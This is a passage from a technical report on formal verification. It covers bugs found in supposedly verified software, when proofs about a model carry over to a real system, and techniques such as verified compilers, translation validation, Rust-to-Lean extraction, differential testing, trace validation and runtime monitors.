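The decompression error is the easiest to follow. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, one adds half of N before dividing and then rounds down. Decompression divides by 2ᵈ, where d is the number of bits in the compressed value, so it should add 2ᵈ⁻¹. The specification added 1,664, which is correct for the neighbouring compression function because that function divides by 3,329. With d = 1, decompressing 0 should give 0, but the specification gives 1,664 ÷ 2 = 832.

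The program people ran used the right constant, but the specification did not. A full proof attempt would have failed on this mismatch and exposed the error. The error survived because Cryspen's build settings made the prover accept the relevant module without checking it. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, is therefore wrong about this bug when it argues that even a completed proof would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition.

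The false statement about 12-bit numbers went undetected for a similar reason. Cryspen's build skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no script in the repository that switched them on. Cryspen's status page nonetheless listed that module as fully verified.

Kobeissi published the first findings on 5 February. A week later Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledged two bugs in unverified code, one of them his own, and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. His reply did not mention several of the faults already reported, including the nonce reuse, but on the same day Cryspen (2026) issued a security advisory that credited Kobeissi with reporting some of the faults it fixed. All four findings about specifications and proofs came after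 the reply, the last on 19 February.

Whether the later findings refuted Bhargavan depends on what counts as verified code. None of the four findings made the running library compute a wrong answer, and the ML-KEM modules concerned had not passed a full check, so on a strict reading nobody had found a bug in verified code. But Cryspen had listed some of that code as verified, and a user could learn otherwise only by reading the source files and build scripts.

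### Faults in the tools that check proofs

A project that does run every proof still depends on the program that runs them. IronFleet's build tool read only the first of two messages from the verifier, and the second indicated whether the prover had crashed. After a crash, the tool therefore treated the program as verified and built it, even if the program asserted something false. Such crashes did happen, because IronFleet's developers had shipped a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which kept it from starting. A third bug let a user interrupt verification and still receive a report of success. All three bugs were in the code surrounding the prover, not in the part that reasons about proofs.

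In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits used a fault in Lean to obtain a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean marked as checked. According to the firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the fault was in a function that extracts part of a text string. Lean has both a logical definition of this function, for use in proofs, and a compiled version, for speed. When the function is used to extract one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

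This mismatch would normally affect only running programs, but Lean's optional native_decide command settles a question by running compiled code and adopts the answer as an axiom. Trail of Bits proved from the logical definition that the piece was empty and used native_decide to establish that it was not. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step of a proof, had made no error. The deduction was valid, and only the added axiom was false. The fault affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, but it could produce false theorems only in proofs that relied on the compiler for answers. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and here the list included the one that native_decide had added. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch within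 five days.

Kernels can also have bugs. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, lecture notes on the work of Fonseca and colleagues, refers students to the Coq developers' list of critical bugs in Coq. The quick repair of Lean supports McCarthy's point about checkers with many users, but a fault in a shared checker can affect everyone who relies on it.

Fonseca and colleagues turned their own tests into a kit that concentrates on specifications, shims and tools and does not test the proved code. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found, missing the stack overflow in Verdi, the interrupted verification and a mistaken assertion in a Chapar client. Because the team designed the kit around these bugs, the result shows that such testing is feasible but doesn't measure how many unknown bugs it would catch.

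### Does verification work, or does the label mislead?

The blogger who tested lean-zip concluded that "verification works where it is applied". Part of this is true by definition. If the specification is right, the formal model fits and the checker is sound, then proved code cannot break its specification, and any fault must be elsewhere. Verdi's stack overflow shows how easily one can class an awkward fault as outside the verified part. The compiler study avoids this circularity because Yang and colleagues judged CompCert by what its compiled programs printed rather than by its own specification. On that test, the proved stage had no known faults, while the same stage in GCC and LLVM had dozens.

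Kobeissi accepts that verification has this value, but complains in *Verification Theatre* that users cannot tell where it stops. Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library, and found the same types of failure in both, but large differences in how openly the projects described their limits. AWS states that it has verified only a subset of its algorithms, only on certain platforms and sometimes only for certain input lengths. It also runs its proofs on every change to the code, so a proof that no longer matches the program should fail soon afterwards. For libcrux, by contrast, flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly supports Kobeissi, cites a figure of 58.4% for the share of deployed ML-KEM code with checked proofs.

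In reply, Bhargavan concedes much of the principle, stressing that a proof about source code is not an unconditional proof about the program that runs, and announces clearer documentation. The evidence that labels actually mislead people comes mostly from this one dispute, so it cannot show how common the problem is. A wider study gives some reason to expect the problem elsewhere. Kolyakov (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, examined how open-source C and Rust projects use bounded model checking, which explores a program's behaviour up to a fixed number of steps. The checks covered most of the code they were aimed at, but they reached a smaller share of larger projects. The label "formally verified" can therefore be quite misleading about a project even when it is true of one of its components.

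An outsider can test such a label without repeating the proofs. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises Kobeissi's method, which needs only a text editor and command-line tools. The outsider searches the build scripts for modules that the prover accepts unchecked, compares the specification's constants and steps with the published standard, confirms that the proofs reach the solver, and then compares the results with the project's public claims.

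The accuracy of the label affects how much effort verification saves. Bhargavan's main argument for verification is that reviewers can concentrate on the code that nobody has proved. HACL*, an older verified library that he helped create, has 135,000 lines generated from verified source, and its unproved code includes about 1,800 lines of supporting C. In nine years of use, people found two errors in its specifications and more in the supporting code, so reviewers are right to start there. But a reviewer of libcrux who relied on its status page would have skipped the module with the false statement about 12-bit numbers.

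## When does a proof about a model hold for the system?

Every formal model leaves something out, and most omissions do no harm. A model can omit the processor's cache when the goal is to prove that binary search finds the right entry, but not when the goal is to prove that a program keeps a secret, because cache timing can reveal the secret. Whether a proof about the model holds for the system depends on how the system's steps correspond to the model's, what kind of property the proof is about, how far the model's numbers are from the system's, and whether the proof's assumptions hold.

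### Matching the system's steps

Computer scientists usually model a changing system as a transition system, which has a set of states, some of them starting states, and allowed steps from one state to another. A run is a sequence of states that begins in a starting state and follows allowed steps. Real systems often have too many states for a model checker to explore, so analysts merge states that differ only in ways that seem irrelevant.

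Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, worked out when this is safe. Let h(s) be the model state that represents the system state s. The model has to meet two conditions:

1. If the system can start in s, the model can start in h(s).
2. If the system can step from s to t, the model can step from h(s) to h(t).

A model that meets both conditions simulates the system. It is an over-approximation, because it allows everything the system can do and possibly more.

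One of their example programs is a countdown timer with a count between 0 and 255. At each tick the count goes down by one unless it is 0, and the alarm is on whenever the count is 0. A user can set a new count at any time. Suppose a model of the timer has only two states, zero and positive. While nobody sets the timer, the model needs three steps: from zero to zero, from positive to zero (because 1 goes to 0), and from positive to positive (because 5 goes to 4).

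In this model, an alarm that is on stays on until someone sets the timer. The same is true of the real timer. If it had a run in which the alarm switched itself off, replacing each state s in that run with h(s) would give a run of the model in which the alarm also switched itself off, and the model has no such run. The argument works for any safety property (a claim that something bad never happens), as long as the model does not merge states that differ in what the property mentions. Here the model must keep 0 separate from the positive counts, because the alarm depends on whether the count is 0.

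An over-approximation can discard a lot of detail and still support a proof. To verify a program that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, Clarke and colleagues replaced one factor and the result with their remainders after division by 5, then repeated this with 7, 9, 11 and 32. Each time, they checked that the result had the right remainder unless the program reported an overflow. Each combination of the five remainders matches only one number below 110,880, the product of the divisors. A 16-bit result is always below 65,536, so the checks together prove that the result itself is right. The checks took less than half an hour of computing time, whereas checking even the remainders on the full multiplier was impractical.

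Some of the failures described earlier are failures of simulation, where the model was not an over-approximation of the system people used. A Java program can compute a midpoint of −497,483,648, a step that Bentley's formal model of binary search does not have. A Wi-Fi client can return to an earlier point when message 3 arrives again, but the clients in the 2005 model could only move forward.

### Claims about what can happen

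The two-state model of the timer also has a run in which the count stays positive forever and no alarm occurs. The real timer has no such run, because it reaches 0 within 255 ticks if nobody touches it. Extra runs in a model don't prevent a proof that something never happens from holding for the system, but a proof that something can happen may rely on a run the system doesn't have. Proving that something can happen requires the opposite relation, in which the system can match every step of the model.

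Some requirements need a model that includes all of the system's behaviour and adds none. *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* (Grumberg, 2002) gives the example of requiring that a system can return to a reset state from every state it can reach. A model with extra steps (an over-approximation) might contain a route to the reset state that the system lacks, and a model with too few steps might omit states from which the system cannot return to the reset state.

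Such a requirement carries over from the model to the system if the two are bisimilar. Two states are bisimilar if they agree on the facts of interest and every step from either one can be matched by a step from the other, so that the two resulting states are also bisimilar. For example, suppose a counter goes from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0, and the only fact of interest is whether the count is even. The counter is bisimilar to a model with two states, even and odd, because the count always alternates between them. The countdown timer is not bisimilar to its two-state model, because the model can always step from positive to zero, but a timer at 5 cannot reach zero in one step.

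Bisimilar systems satisfy the same statements in the logics that model checkers normally use. But Clarke and colleagues found that requiring an exact match generally allows very little simplification. They used over-approximations instead to verify an arithmetic circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

An over-approximation can violate a property that the system satisfies. If nobody touches the timer, its alarm eventually comes on, but a model checker would report a violation in the two-state model, which has a run in which the count stays positive forever. A failed check on an over-approximation therefore doesn't show whether the system satisfies the property. Usually the analyst adds detail to the model and checks again. For this property that doesn't help much, because any model that merges two positive counts has a run that never reaches zero.

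Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s, applies the same idea directly to the text of a program. It carries out the program's operations on descriptions of values, such as the ranges used in interval analysis, instead of on the values themselves. Because the list is limited to 2³⁰ entries, ranges for low and high are enough to prove that their sum in a binary search never overflows. But ranges also produce false alarms. If x lies between 0 and 10, interval analysis places x − x between −10 and 10, although it is always 0. *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2008) explains that no automatic tool can decide every interesting property of every program. A tool that always finishes and never misses a fault must therefore sometimes raise a false alarm.

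Liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, need extra care. The theorem of Clarke and colleagues covers them, but it assumes that every run continues forever and that each step of the system matches exactly one step of the model. Many proofs about real software use a looser relation, because one operation in the model may take hundreds of machine instructions, most of which leave the model's state unchanged. A system that loops forever on such instructions satisfies this looser relation without finishing the operation. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) addresses a related difficulty by adding a progress condition to the simulation.

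### Properties that refinement can destroy

An implementation refines a specification if the specification allows every run of the implementation. In that case, any property that holds for every run the specification allows also holds for every run of the implementation. This applies to any property that one can judge from each run separately, such as a program never writing to the network after reading a file.

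A proof that a specification keeps a secret may not hold for the implementation, even if the specification allows every output the implementation produces. Suppose a system holds a secret bit, and its specification lets it output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. An implementation that always outputs the secret meets this specification but reveals the bit. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses nearly the same example.

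| Secret | Output | Specification | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Allows it | Does it |
| 0 | 1 | Allows it | Never does it |
| 1 | 0 | Allows it | Never does it |
| 1 | 1 | Allows it | Does it |

The implementation is a refinement because it does only what the specification allows. Someone who sees the output 1 cannot rule out either secret under the specification, but under the implementation they can infer that the secret is 1. The implementation leaks the secret because it omits the other two runs that the specification allows, although each of its own two runs is acceptable in itself.

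Clarkson and Schneider use the term hyperproperty for a property of a system's whole set of runs. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) had already shown that secrecy of this kind cannot be a property of single runs. If every run in a set has some property, so does every run in any subset, but secrecy can hold for a set and fail for a subset. It holds for the set of all conceivable runs, because any output can occur with any secret, and fails for the subset in which the output copies the secret.

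A designer can cause such a leak by accident. *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001) gives an example in which two public events, A and B, and a secret event, S, can occur in any order. The designer then decides that B may occur only after A or S. Anyone who now sees B without having seen A knows that S has happened.

*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example, adapted from ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems. One program may send messages to a second, but the second must not pass anything back. A safe version of the sending procedure discards a message without telling the sender if the receiver's queue is full. An unsafe version tells the sender that the queue is full, so the receiver can signal to the sender by filling or emptying its queue. Both versions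 refine the same specification. Sun and colleagues found that two hidden channels known from the single-core version of the standard also exist in the multicore version, and they proved a revised design secure.

They did so with a stronger form of refinement. Whenever a step of the implementation changes what some program can observe, the corresponding step of the specification must do the same, and the security policy must treat the two steps alike. In their two case studies, this took little more work than ordinary refinement.

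Compilers can cause the same problem. Constant-time code avoids branching on a secret bit, for example by using arithmetic to choose between two values. A compiler may recognise the arithmetic and replace it with a branch. The result is the same for every input, so the compiler is correct by the usual standard. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of GCC and LLVM. In 44,604 experiments, they ran the compiled code with different secret keys and checked whether its branches and memory accesses differed. In several libraries they found differences that a compiler had introduced, including in code whose source had been formally verified to be free of them. They did not assess how many of these an attacker could exploit.

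One remedy is to prove separately that the compiler preserves the protection. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of this for a slightly modified CompCert and for Jasmin, a compiler for cryptographic code.

Refinement does preserve a hyperproperty if removing runs can never make it false. An example is observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that look the same to the public at the start continue to look the same. If a designer proves this for a specification, it also holds for every refinement. But the one-bit specification above does not satisfy it, because that specification allows two different outputs from the same public start. The designer would have to remove that choice of outputs, even though it was harmless in the specification.

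Limits on averages are hyperproperties too. Suppose a specification allows two equally common runs, with response times of 0.2 and 1.4 seconds. Its mean of 0.8 seconds meets a limit of one second. An implementation with only the slower run refines the specification, but its mean of 1.4 seconds exceeds the limit.

### Margins for approximate models

Many models produce numbers close to a system's without matching its steps exactly. The multiplication program that Clarke and colleagues verified shows how this affects a proof. A program that always reported an overflow would have passed their checks on remainders, so they checked the overflow signal with another model, which recorded only how many binary digits each number has. If the two factors have 16 or fewer digits in total, the product fits into 16 bits. If they have 18 or more, it does not. If they have 17, the digit counts don't determine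 whether it fits. Both 255 × 256 and 255 × 511 multiply an 8-digit binary number by a 9-digit one, but the first product, 65,280, fits and the second, 130,305, does not.

The same reasoning applies to a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate an AI model. Let f(x) be the AI model's output on input x and g(x) the surrogate's. Suppose that on every input in some domain the two differ by at most d:

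|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ d

Suppose also that someone has proved that the surrogate exceeds a threshold t by at least m throughout the domain. Then:

f(x) ≥ g(x) − d ≥ t + m − d

If m is greater than d, the AI model exceeds the threshold on every input in the domain as well.

For example, let f(x) be a driving model's score for braking minus its score for carrying on, so that the car brakes whenever f(x) is above 0. The domain is a set of situations with a pedestrian ahead. If, in all of them, the surrogate's value is at least 0.30 and within 0.10 of f(x), then f(x) is at least 0.20 and the car brakes every time. This proves nothing about situations outside the domain. It also covers only one decision at a time, and errors can build up over a long series of decisions.

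An average error of 0.10 does not show that the car will brake in every situation. Suppose the domain contains ten situations and the surrogate gives 0.30 in each. The AI model also gives 0.30 in nine of them, but in the tenth it gives −0.70 and the car does not brake. The error there is 1.00, so the average over all ten is 0.10.

The average does limit how common such failures are. The car fails to brake only if the error is at least 0.30. If more than a third of the situations had errors that large, the average would exceed 0.10, so the car brakes in at least two thirds of them. This guarantee holds only for the mix of situations used to compute the average. If the tenth situation is the only one with fog, the car fails in fog every time.

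A margin argument therefore needs a bound on the largest error, and testing alone cannot supply one, because the worst input may be one that nobody tried. Testing is enough if one also knows how quickly f and g can change. Suppose that neither changes by more than 3 per unit of distance, that every input in the domain lies within 0.01 of a tested one, and that the largest difference in the tests is 0.04. Between a tested input and its untested neighbours, f and g can each change by at most 0.03, so:

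d = 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.10

This takes 50 tests for a single input variable between 0 and 1. It takes 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, for ten variables if distance is measured as the largest change in any one of them. An image has thousands of variables, so for most neural networks a bound on the largest error has to come from analysing the functions themselves.

### Evidence for the assumptions

Most useful theorems about systems have the form "if A, then P", where A describes the system's environment. McLean explains how Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport built this form into the specification itself. Their specification contains every run with the desired behaviour and every run in which the environment breaks the rules for inputs. Once the environment breaks a rule, anything the system does satisfies the specification.

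The security proof by Sun and colleagues explicitly assumes that the choice of which program runs next does not depend on any secret, and that nobody can observe timing. If a real scheduler gives a program more time when a secret bit is 1, another program may be able to work out the bit from its own delays. The theorem is still true of the model, but it does not show that the real system keeps the bit secret.

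How often P holds in service then depends on how often A does. Suppose a theorem needs two assumptions, and field data show that one fails in at most 1 run in 1,000 and the other in at most 2 in 1,000. Then P holds in at least 997 of every 1,000 runs. The proof and these data cannot support a higher figure, however carefully the proof is checked. Engineers can test some assumptions while the system is running, but others need separate studies or long experience.

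An assumption can also make a theorem trivially true. For example, a system that never receives a request satisfies the requirement that it grant every request. Grumberg therefore recommends a "sanity check" that some run contains a request. Checking this on an over-approximation isn't enough, because the over-approximation may include runs that the real system can't produce. A single recorded run of the real system that contains a request is enough. Likewise, one observed run in which all the assumptions hold shows that they don't contradict one another.

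### A test for translations

A formal model is a translation of a system into mathematics, whether a person writes it or a tool generates it. Anyone relying on a proof about the model can check five things. If any of them fails, the conclusion may still be true of the system, but it needs evidence other than the proof.

| What to check | What transfer requires | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
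| Direction of the relation | For "never" claims, the model can match every step of the system; for "can" claims, the system can match every step of the model; for mixed claims, both | Binary search in Java reaches a negative midpoint that its model cannot reach |
| Kind of property | One can judge the property from single runs, or removing runs cannot make it false; otherwise, the proof must use a stronger relation that preserves it | A compiler turns constant-time arithmetic into a branch on a secret |
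| Domain | The relation holds on every input the system will receive in service | A user compresses a two-gigabyte file with lean-zip, whose theorem stops at one gigabyte |
| Error bound | The largest error over the whole domain is smaller than the margin | The surrogate clears the threshold by 0.30, but only its average error is known |
| Evidence for the assumptions | Each assumption has evidence from the deployed system and its surroundings | Chapar's proof assumes a reliable network, but its servers communicate by UDP |

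## How can engineers tie a formal model to the code that runs?

To apply a proof about the model to the running system, engineers have to show that the system's steps match the model's. They can prove this once for a translator, check it for each translation, test it on sample inputs, or watch for mismatches while the system runs. These approaches differ greatly in how much work they take and in what they leave in the trusted computing base.

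### Proving a compiler correct

Leroy (2009), in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, describes the theorem that lets many proofs about source code transfer to the machine code that CompCert produces. Suppose CompCert translates a source program S into machine code C without reporting an error, and S has no undefined behaviour. Then:

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(S)

A behaviour here is a program's sequence of inputs and outputs, together with whether the program finishes or runs forever. The theorem is therefore that C refines S.

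CompCert translates programs in more than a dozen passes. Its developers proved a simulation for each pass, and the simulations combine into the compiler's correctness theorem. Assigning a program's variables to the processor's few registers is hard to do well, so they left that to unverified code and verified only a small checker that accepts or rejects each assignment. A bad assignment can make compilation fail, but it can't produce a wrong program.

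The theorem does not cover running time or memory use, so a compiled program can still run out of stack, as Verdi's server did. Users must also trust the proof assistant Coq, the assembler, and the formal descriptions of C and of the processor. The PowerPC bugs that Csmith found were in a description of this kind.

### Checking one compilation at a time

Many projects can't switch to a verified compiler. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel, had a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification, but they compiled that code with GCC. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) checked what GCC had produced instead of proving anything about GCC itself. For each function in the kernel, they did the following:

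1. A decompiler turned the machine code into a mathematical function and proved that this function matches a detailed model of the ARM processor.
2. Another tool converted the C function, with the meaning it had in the earlier proof, into the same form.
3. A search program worked out which points in the two versions correspond, which is difficult mainly for loops.
4. Automatic solvers then looked for an input on which the binary does something the C code does not allow.

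If the solvers show that no such input exists, the binary refines the C code. The check succeeded for all roughly 9,500 lines of C in the original proof when GCC used a modest level of optimisation, and for most of them at the next level up. Like the original proof, the check did not cover the kernel's hand-written assembly or its direct accesses to hardware.

This replaces GCC in the trusted computing base with the processor model and the solvers. The result holds for one binary, so the team has to repeat the check after every build. A failed check may mean either that the compiler made a mistake or that it used an optimisation the search program can't handle.

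### Extracting a model from production code

A compiler proof starts from source code, so engineers must still prove properties of that source. The HACL* developers wrote their library in a verification language and generated C from it. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, report that product engineers distrust such generated code because they fear they could never maintain it. Ho and colleagues instead extract a formal model from the Rust code that programmers wrote.

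Engineers can use two tools, Charon and Aeneas, to translate Rust code into a Lean model. Charon takes MIR, the form of the program that the Rust compiler uses internally, and rewrites it in a smaller language called LLBC. Aeneas then turns LLBC into Lean functions, which can return values but cannot change memory. This is possible because, while one part of a Rust program holds a reference through which it can change some data, no other part can use that data. Aeneas can therefore replace "change x" with "return a new x" without affecting anything else.

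Ho and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified function from ML-KEM that finds the remainder of x after division by 3,329 without dividing by it:

q = ⌊x × 1,290,168 ÷ 2³²⌋  
result = x − 3,329 × q

The constant 1,290,168 is 2³² ÷ 3,329, rounded up. Given 5,000, the function computes q = 1 and returns 1,671. In the Lean version, each multiplication or subtraction either gives a number or fails because the result does not fit into 64 bits. The theorem states that for every x below 6,658 the function returns the correct remainder and no step fails. If someone translated a 32-bit binary search this way, they could not prove that low + high fits into 32 bits until they limited the length of the list.

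Ho and colleagues applied the method to SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. They verified 16,680 lines of Rust, some deployed and some experimental, and found minor flaws. AI agents wrote most of the proofs. Lean checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the agents, but people still have to review the 2,827 lines of specifications.

The proofs still depend on a long list of trusted components, including Charon, Aeneas, the Rust compiler and Lean, along with native_decide, the Lean command used in the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The team also wrote models of 133 low-level operations, most of them special processor instructions. They wrote 122 in Rust, which let them compare the models with real hardware, and stated the other 11 as axioms. The proofs do not cover timing leaks.

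Sources differ on how far Aeneas itself has been justified. *Sound Borrow-Checking for Rust via Symbolic Semantics (Long Version)* (2024) explains that Aeneas first executes the LLBC program symbolically, then builds the final functions from the record of that execution. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) reports a proof that the symbolic execution is sound for LLBC programs. But an argument connecting the whole translation to Rust's actual meaning is still future work, according to *Corten* (2026), which presents a rival tool. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* therefore goes too far when it treats properties proved of the translation as guaranteed to hold for the original Rust.

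Production code also often uses features that the tools can't handle. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes eight verification targets in software that produces cryptographic proofs of computations. One function, fold_matrix, works for many number types, but Aeneas needed a version for a single type. The team wrote a simpler function, fold_step, and proved that it matches the mathematical definition. They state that fold_step is equivalent to the production code but give no proof, so this link depends on human judgement, as it does for a model written entirely by hand.

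Klaus and colleagues also provide an example of a summary that overstates progress. Their table lists six proved theorems for one scheduling function, but they explain in the text that an AI prover completed two and that the other four still contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

### Three gaps in hax

Cryspen's tool hax, which helped verify libcrux, translates Rust into F*, Lean and several other languages. For F*, it starts from an earlier internal form of the program than Charon does and removes Rust features one at a time, for example by replacing a mutable variable with a series of new variables. Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues say in *hax* that they have no formal guarantee that the translation is correct. Instead, they test it by translating a program's tests along with the program and running them in F*.

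In *Verification Facade* (April 2026), Kobeissi examined whether the translation to F* can be trusted and identified three classes of gap. All five of the study's demonstration programs compile, pass their functional tests and go through hax without a warning.

The F* model that hax generates can differ from the Rust program. For example, to show that a "while" loop ends, F* needs a quantity that shrinks on every pass. If the programmer supplies none, hax uses the constant 0, and F* then has to prove that 0 is less than 0. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* describes the result as a loop about which F* can prove nothing. The F* model also treats integer overflow as an error, but Rust programs compiled for release normally wrap around.

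The F* library assumed 113 operations without proof, declaring them but not defining them. They made up about 19% of its model of integers. One was bit rotation, which shifts a number's bits and moves those that fall off one end to the other. Its declaration specified that the result is a number, but not which number.

A programmer can tell hax to assume a fact without proving it. The instruction has no effect on the Rust program, but the assumption becomes an axiom in F*. If it is false, it can make every statement provable, as the false axiom in Lean did.

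The last of these is the most dangerous, because it can lead F* to accept a false theorem about code it has fully checked. The other two mostly make proofs weaker or impossible. Nobody can prove that 0 is less than 0, so an attempt to verify the loop should fail. In Cryspen's January 2026 tutorial on hax's Lean version, reproduced alongside Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026), the build does fail until the author supplies a shrinking quantity. F* also rejected both of Kobeissi's programs with such loops, though Symbolic Software attributes this to an unrelated limitation of F*. The danger arises when a project tells the prover to accept such a module unchecked, which Symbolic Software says is how projects handle these loops in practice.

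The undefined rotation also does limited harm. F* has no definition of what rotating by 15 bits does, so it cannot prove that this equals rotating by 16. A specification that uses the same operation with the right number would therefore still expose a wrong one in the code. Without such a specification, a proof that the code never crashes would not show whether it rotates correctly. The difference in overflow behavior matters only when a caller breaks the function's stated conditions. If every caller is proved to meet them, neither version overflows.

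Symbolic Software agrees that hax genuinely verifies simple functions whose loops have fixed bounds. Klaus and colleagues, who used hax for some of their targets, cite the study and report that they kept to such functions.

Two months before the study appeared, Bhargavan had listed hax among the things libcrux's developers need to review and test. Cryspen's later release notes don't mention the study, but some of the changes address its criticisms. Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* for May (2026) lists a concrete definition of left rotation for F*. Version 0.4 replaced hax's own translation to Lean with Charon and Aeneas. Symbolic Software had argued that fixing two deeper problems, with references and with the clean-up code Rust runs automatically, would require working from MIR, as Aeneas does. The F* translation still uses the older engine.

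According to Cryspen's *Core-models*, the developers now write their models of Rust's standard library in Rust and test them against the real library on generated inputs. With a few exceptions, the tests must cover every line of the models. The models cover only about a fifth of the items in the parts of Rust's core library that Cryspen has begun to model.

### Comparing the model and the code on generated inputs

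Amazon Web Services chose to test, rather than prove, that the code for Cedar matches its formal model. Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain in *How We Built Cedar* that they wrote the production code in Rust and, separately, a much shorter model in Lean. They proved properties of the model, for example that a request is denied if any rule forbids it. They then ran both on millions of generated inputs and compared the answers, a method known as differential testing.

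They considered compiling the Lean model to C and deploying that instead, but engineers would have struggled to debug the generated code. They also considered verifying the Rust code directly, but judged in 2024 that the tools weren't ready.

Useful inputs were hard to generate. If the rules, data and request are generated independently at random, the rules mostly refer to things that don't exist, and the test exercises little beyond the error handling. The team therefore generates a description of the application first, and then data, rules and requests that fit it. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in one typical run were just "true" or "false". A new generator cut this to 9.7%.

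Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs while writing the model and its proofs, and 21 through testing. Ten of the 21 were found by comparing the model with the code, and the rest by testing the Rust code alone. A disagreement does not show which side is wrong. In one case, the Lean model rejected a valid internet address that the Rust code correctly accepted.

Statistics can show how much a clean test run is worth. Suppose n independent random inputs produce no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement were 3/n, the chance of such a clean run would be about

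(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

With three million inputs, one can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about one input in a million causes a disagreement. This bound applies only to inputs drawn from the generator's distribution, and an attacker chooses inputs differently. Cedar's fuzzer also favours inputs likely to reach code it has not yet run, so its inputs are not independent.

The team lists nine bugs that testing missed. In one, the Rust code implemented a basic Cedar operator incorrectly, but the generator never produced an input that revealed the error. In another, the component that checks rules in advance never finished on certain rare inputs. The team found that bug because Lean requires a proof that every such function terminates.

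### Checking the logs of a running system

Comparing outputs works less well for distributed systems, in which the order of messages affects the result. Microsoft instead uses trace validation for its Confidential Consortium Framework, a platform for secure cloud services. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*. The servers' protocol has a specification in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and steps. The C++ code logs events as it runs, such as a server becoming leader or receiving a message. A model checker then looks for a run of the specification that matches the log line by line.

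If no run of the specification matches the log, the system did something the specification does not allow, or the specification or the logging is wrong. Searching for a match checks the simulation condition on the steps that occurred. Logs rarely record every variable, so the model checker may fill in missing values in any way the specification permits. The less a log contains, the easier it is to match, so a faulty run can pass.

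Howard and colleagues found six subtle bugs in the design and the code before any affected customers. They also made trace validation part of the automatic tests for each code change, so the specification can't fall out of date unnoticed. Trace validation gives no assurance about sequences of events that never occur in the logged runs.

### Monitoring the system in service

Tests and logs from development can't show whether the system will meet the model's assumptions later. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex, first published in 2014, checks this while the system runs. It is designed for machines controlled by software, such as cars and robots, whose formal models describe both the controller and its physical surroundings. ModelPlex starts with a model already proved safe and derives a formula that compares successive measurements. It also proves that the model allows any step that satisfies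 the formula.

Take a water tank that holds 100 litres and a controller that can adjust the inflow at least every 2 seconds. If the level is x litres, the model lets the controller choose any inflow f, in litres per second, that satisfies:

f ≤ (100 − x) ÷ 2

The tank can't overflow in the model, because at most 2f litres arrive before the next decision and 2f is at most 100 − x. Suppose the level x is 90, so the limit on f is 5. If the real controller, which might be an unverified neural network, outputs f = 7, the monitor rejects it and closes the valve. The proof then covers the controller and monitor together, however the controller computes f.

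A second check compares the measured water level with the level the model predicts. If the valve lets in 5 litres per second for one second, the level should rise from 90 to 95. If the sensor shows 98, the model is wrong, perhaps because someone has connected another pipe. The monitor detects this only after it has happened. Closing the valve may not help, since water still comes in through the other pipe, and nobody has proved that the fallback is safe when the model is wrong.

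Mitsch and Platzer therefore also derive monitors that allow for limited disturbances. If unknown sources can add at most 1 litre per second, the controller has to keep f + 1 within the limit, so at a level of 90 it may choose an f of at most 4. A larger allowance covers larger disturbances but makes the controller more cautious. Engineers still have to trust the sensors, the monitor's timing and the bound on disturbances.

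### Cost and strength

| Technique | What the evidence covers | What stays trusted | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler (CompCert) | Every program it compiles, on every input | Formal descriptions of the language and processor; assembler | Years of expert work on the compiler |
| Translation validation (seL4) | One binary, on every input | Processor model; solvers | A new check for each build |
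| Extraction (Aeneas, hax) | The extracted code, on every input, if the translation is right | Translator; library models; compiler | Writing proofs and repairing them as the code changes |
| Differential testing (Cedar) | The inputs tried | Agreement on all other inputs | Good generators; daily computing time |
| Trace validation (Microsoft's framework) | The runs logged | The logging; all other runs | Keeping specification and logging up to date |
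| Runtime monitor (ModelPlex) | The current run, including measured surroundings | Sensors; fallback; bounds on disturbances | Computation at each step; caution when the monitor intervenes |

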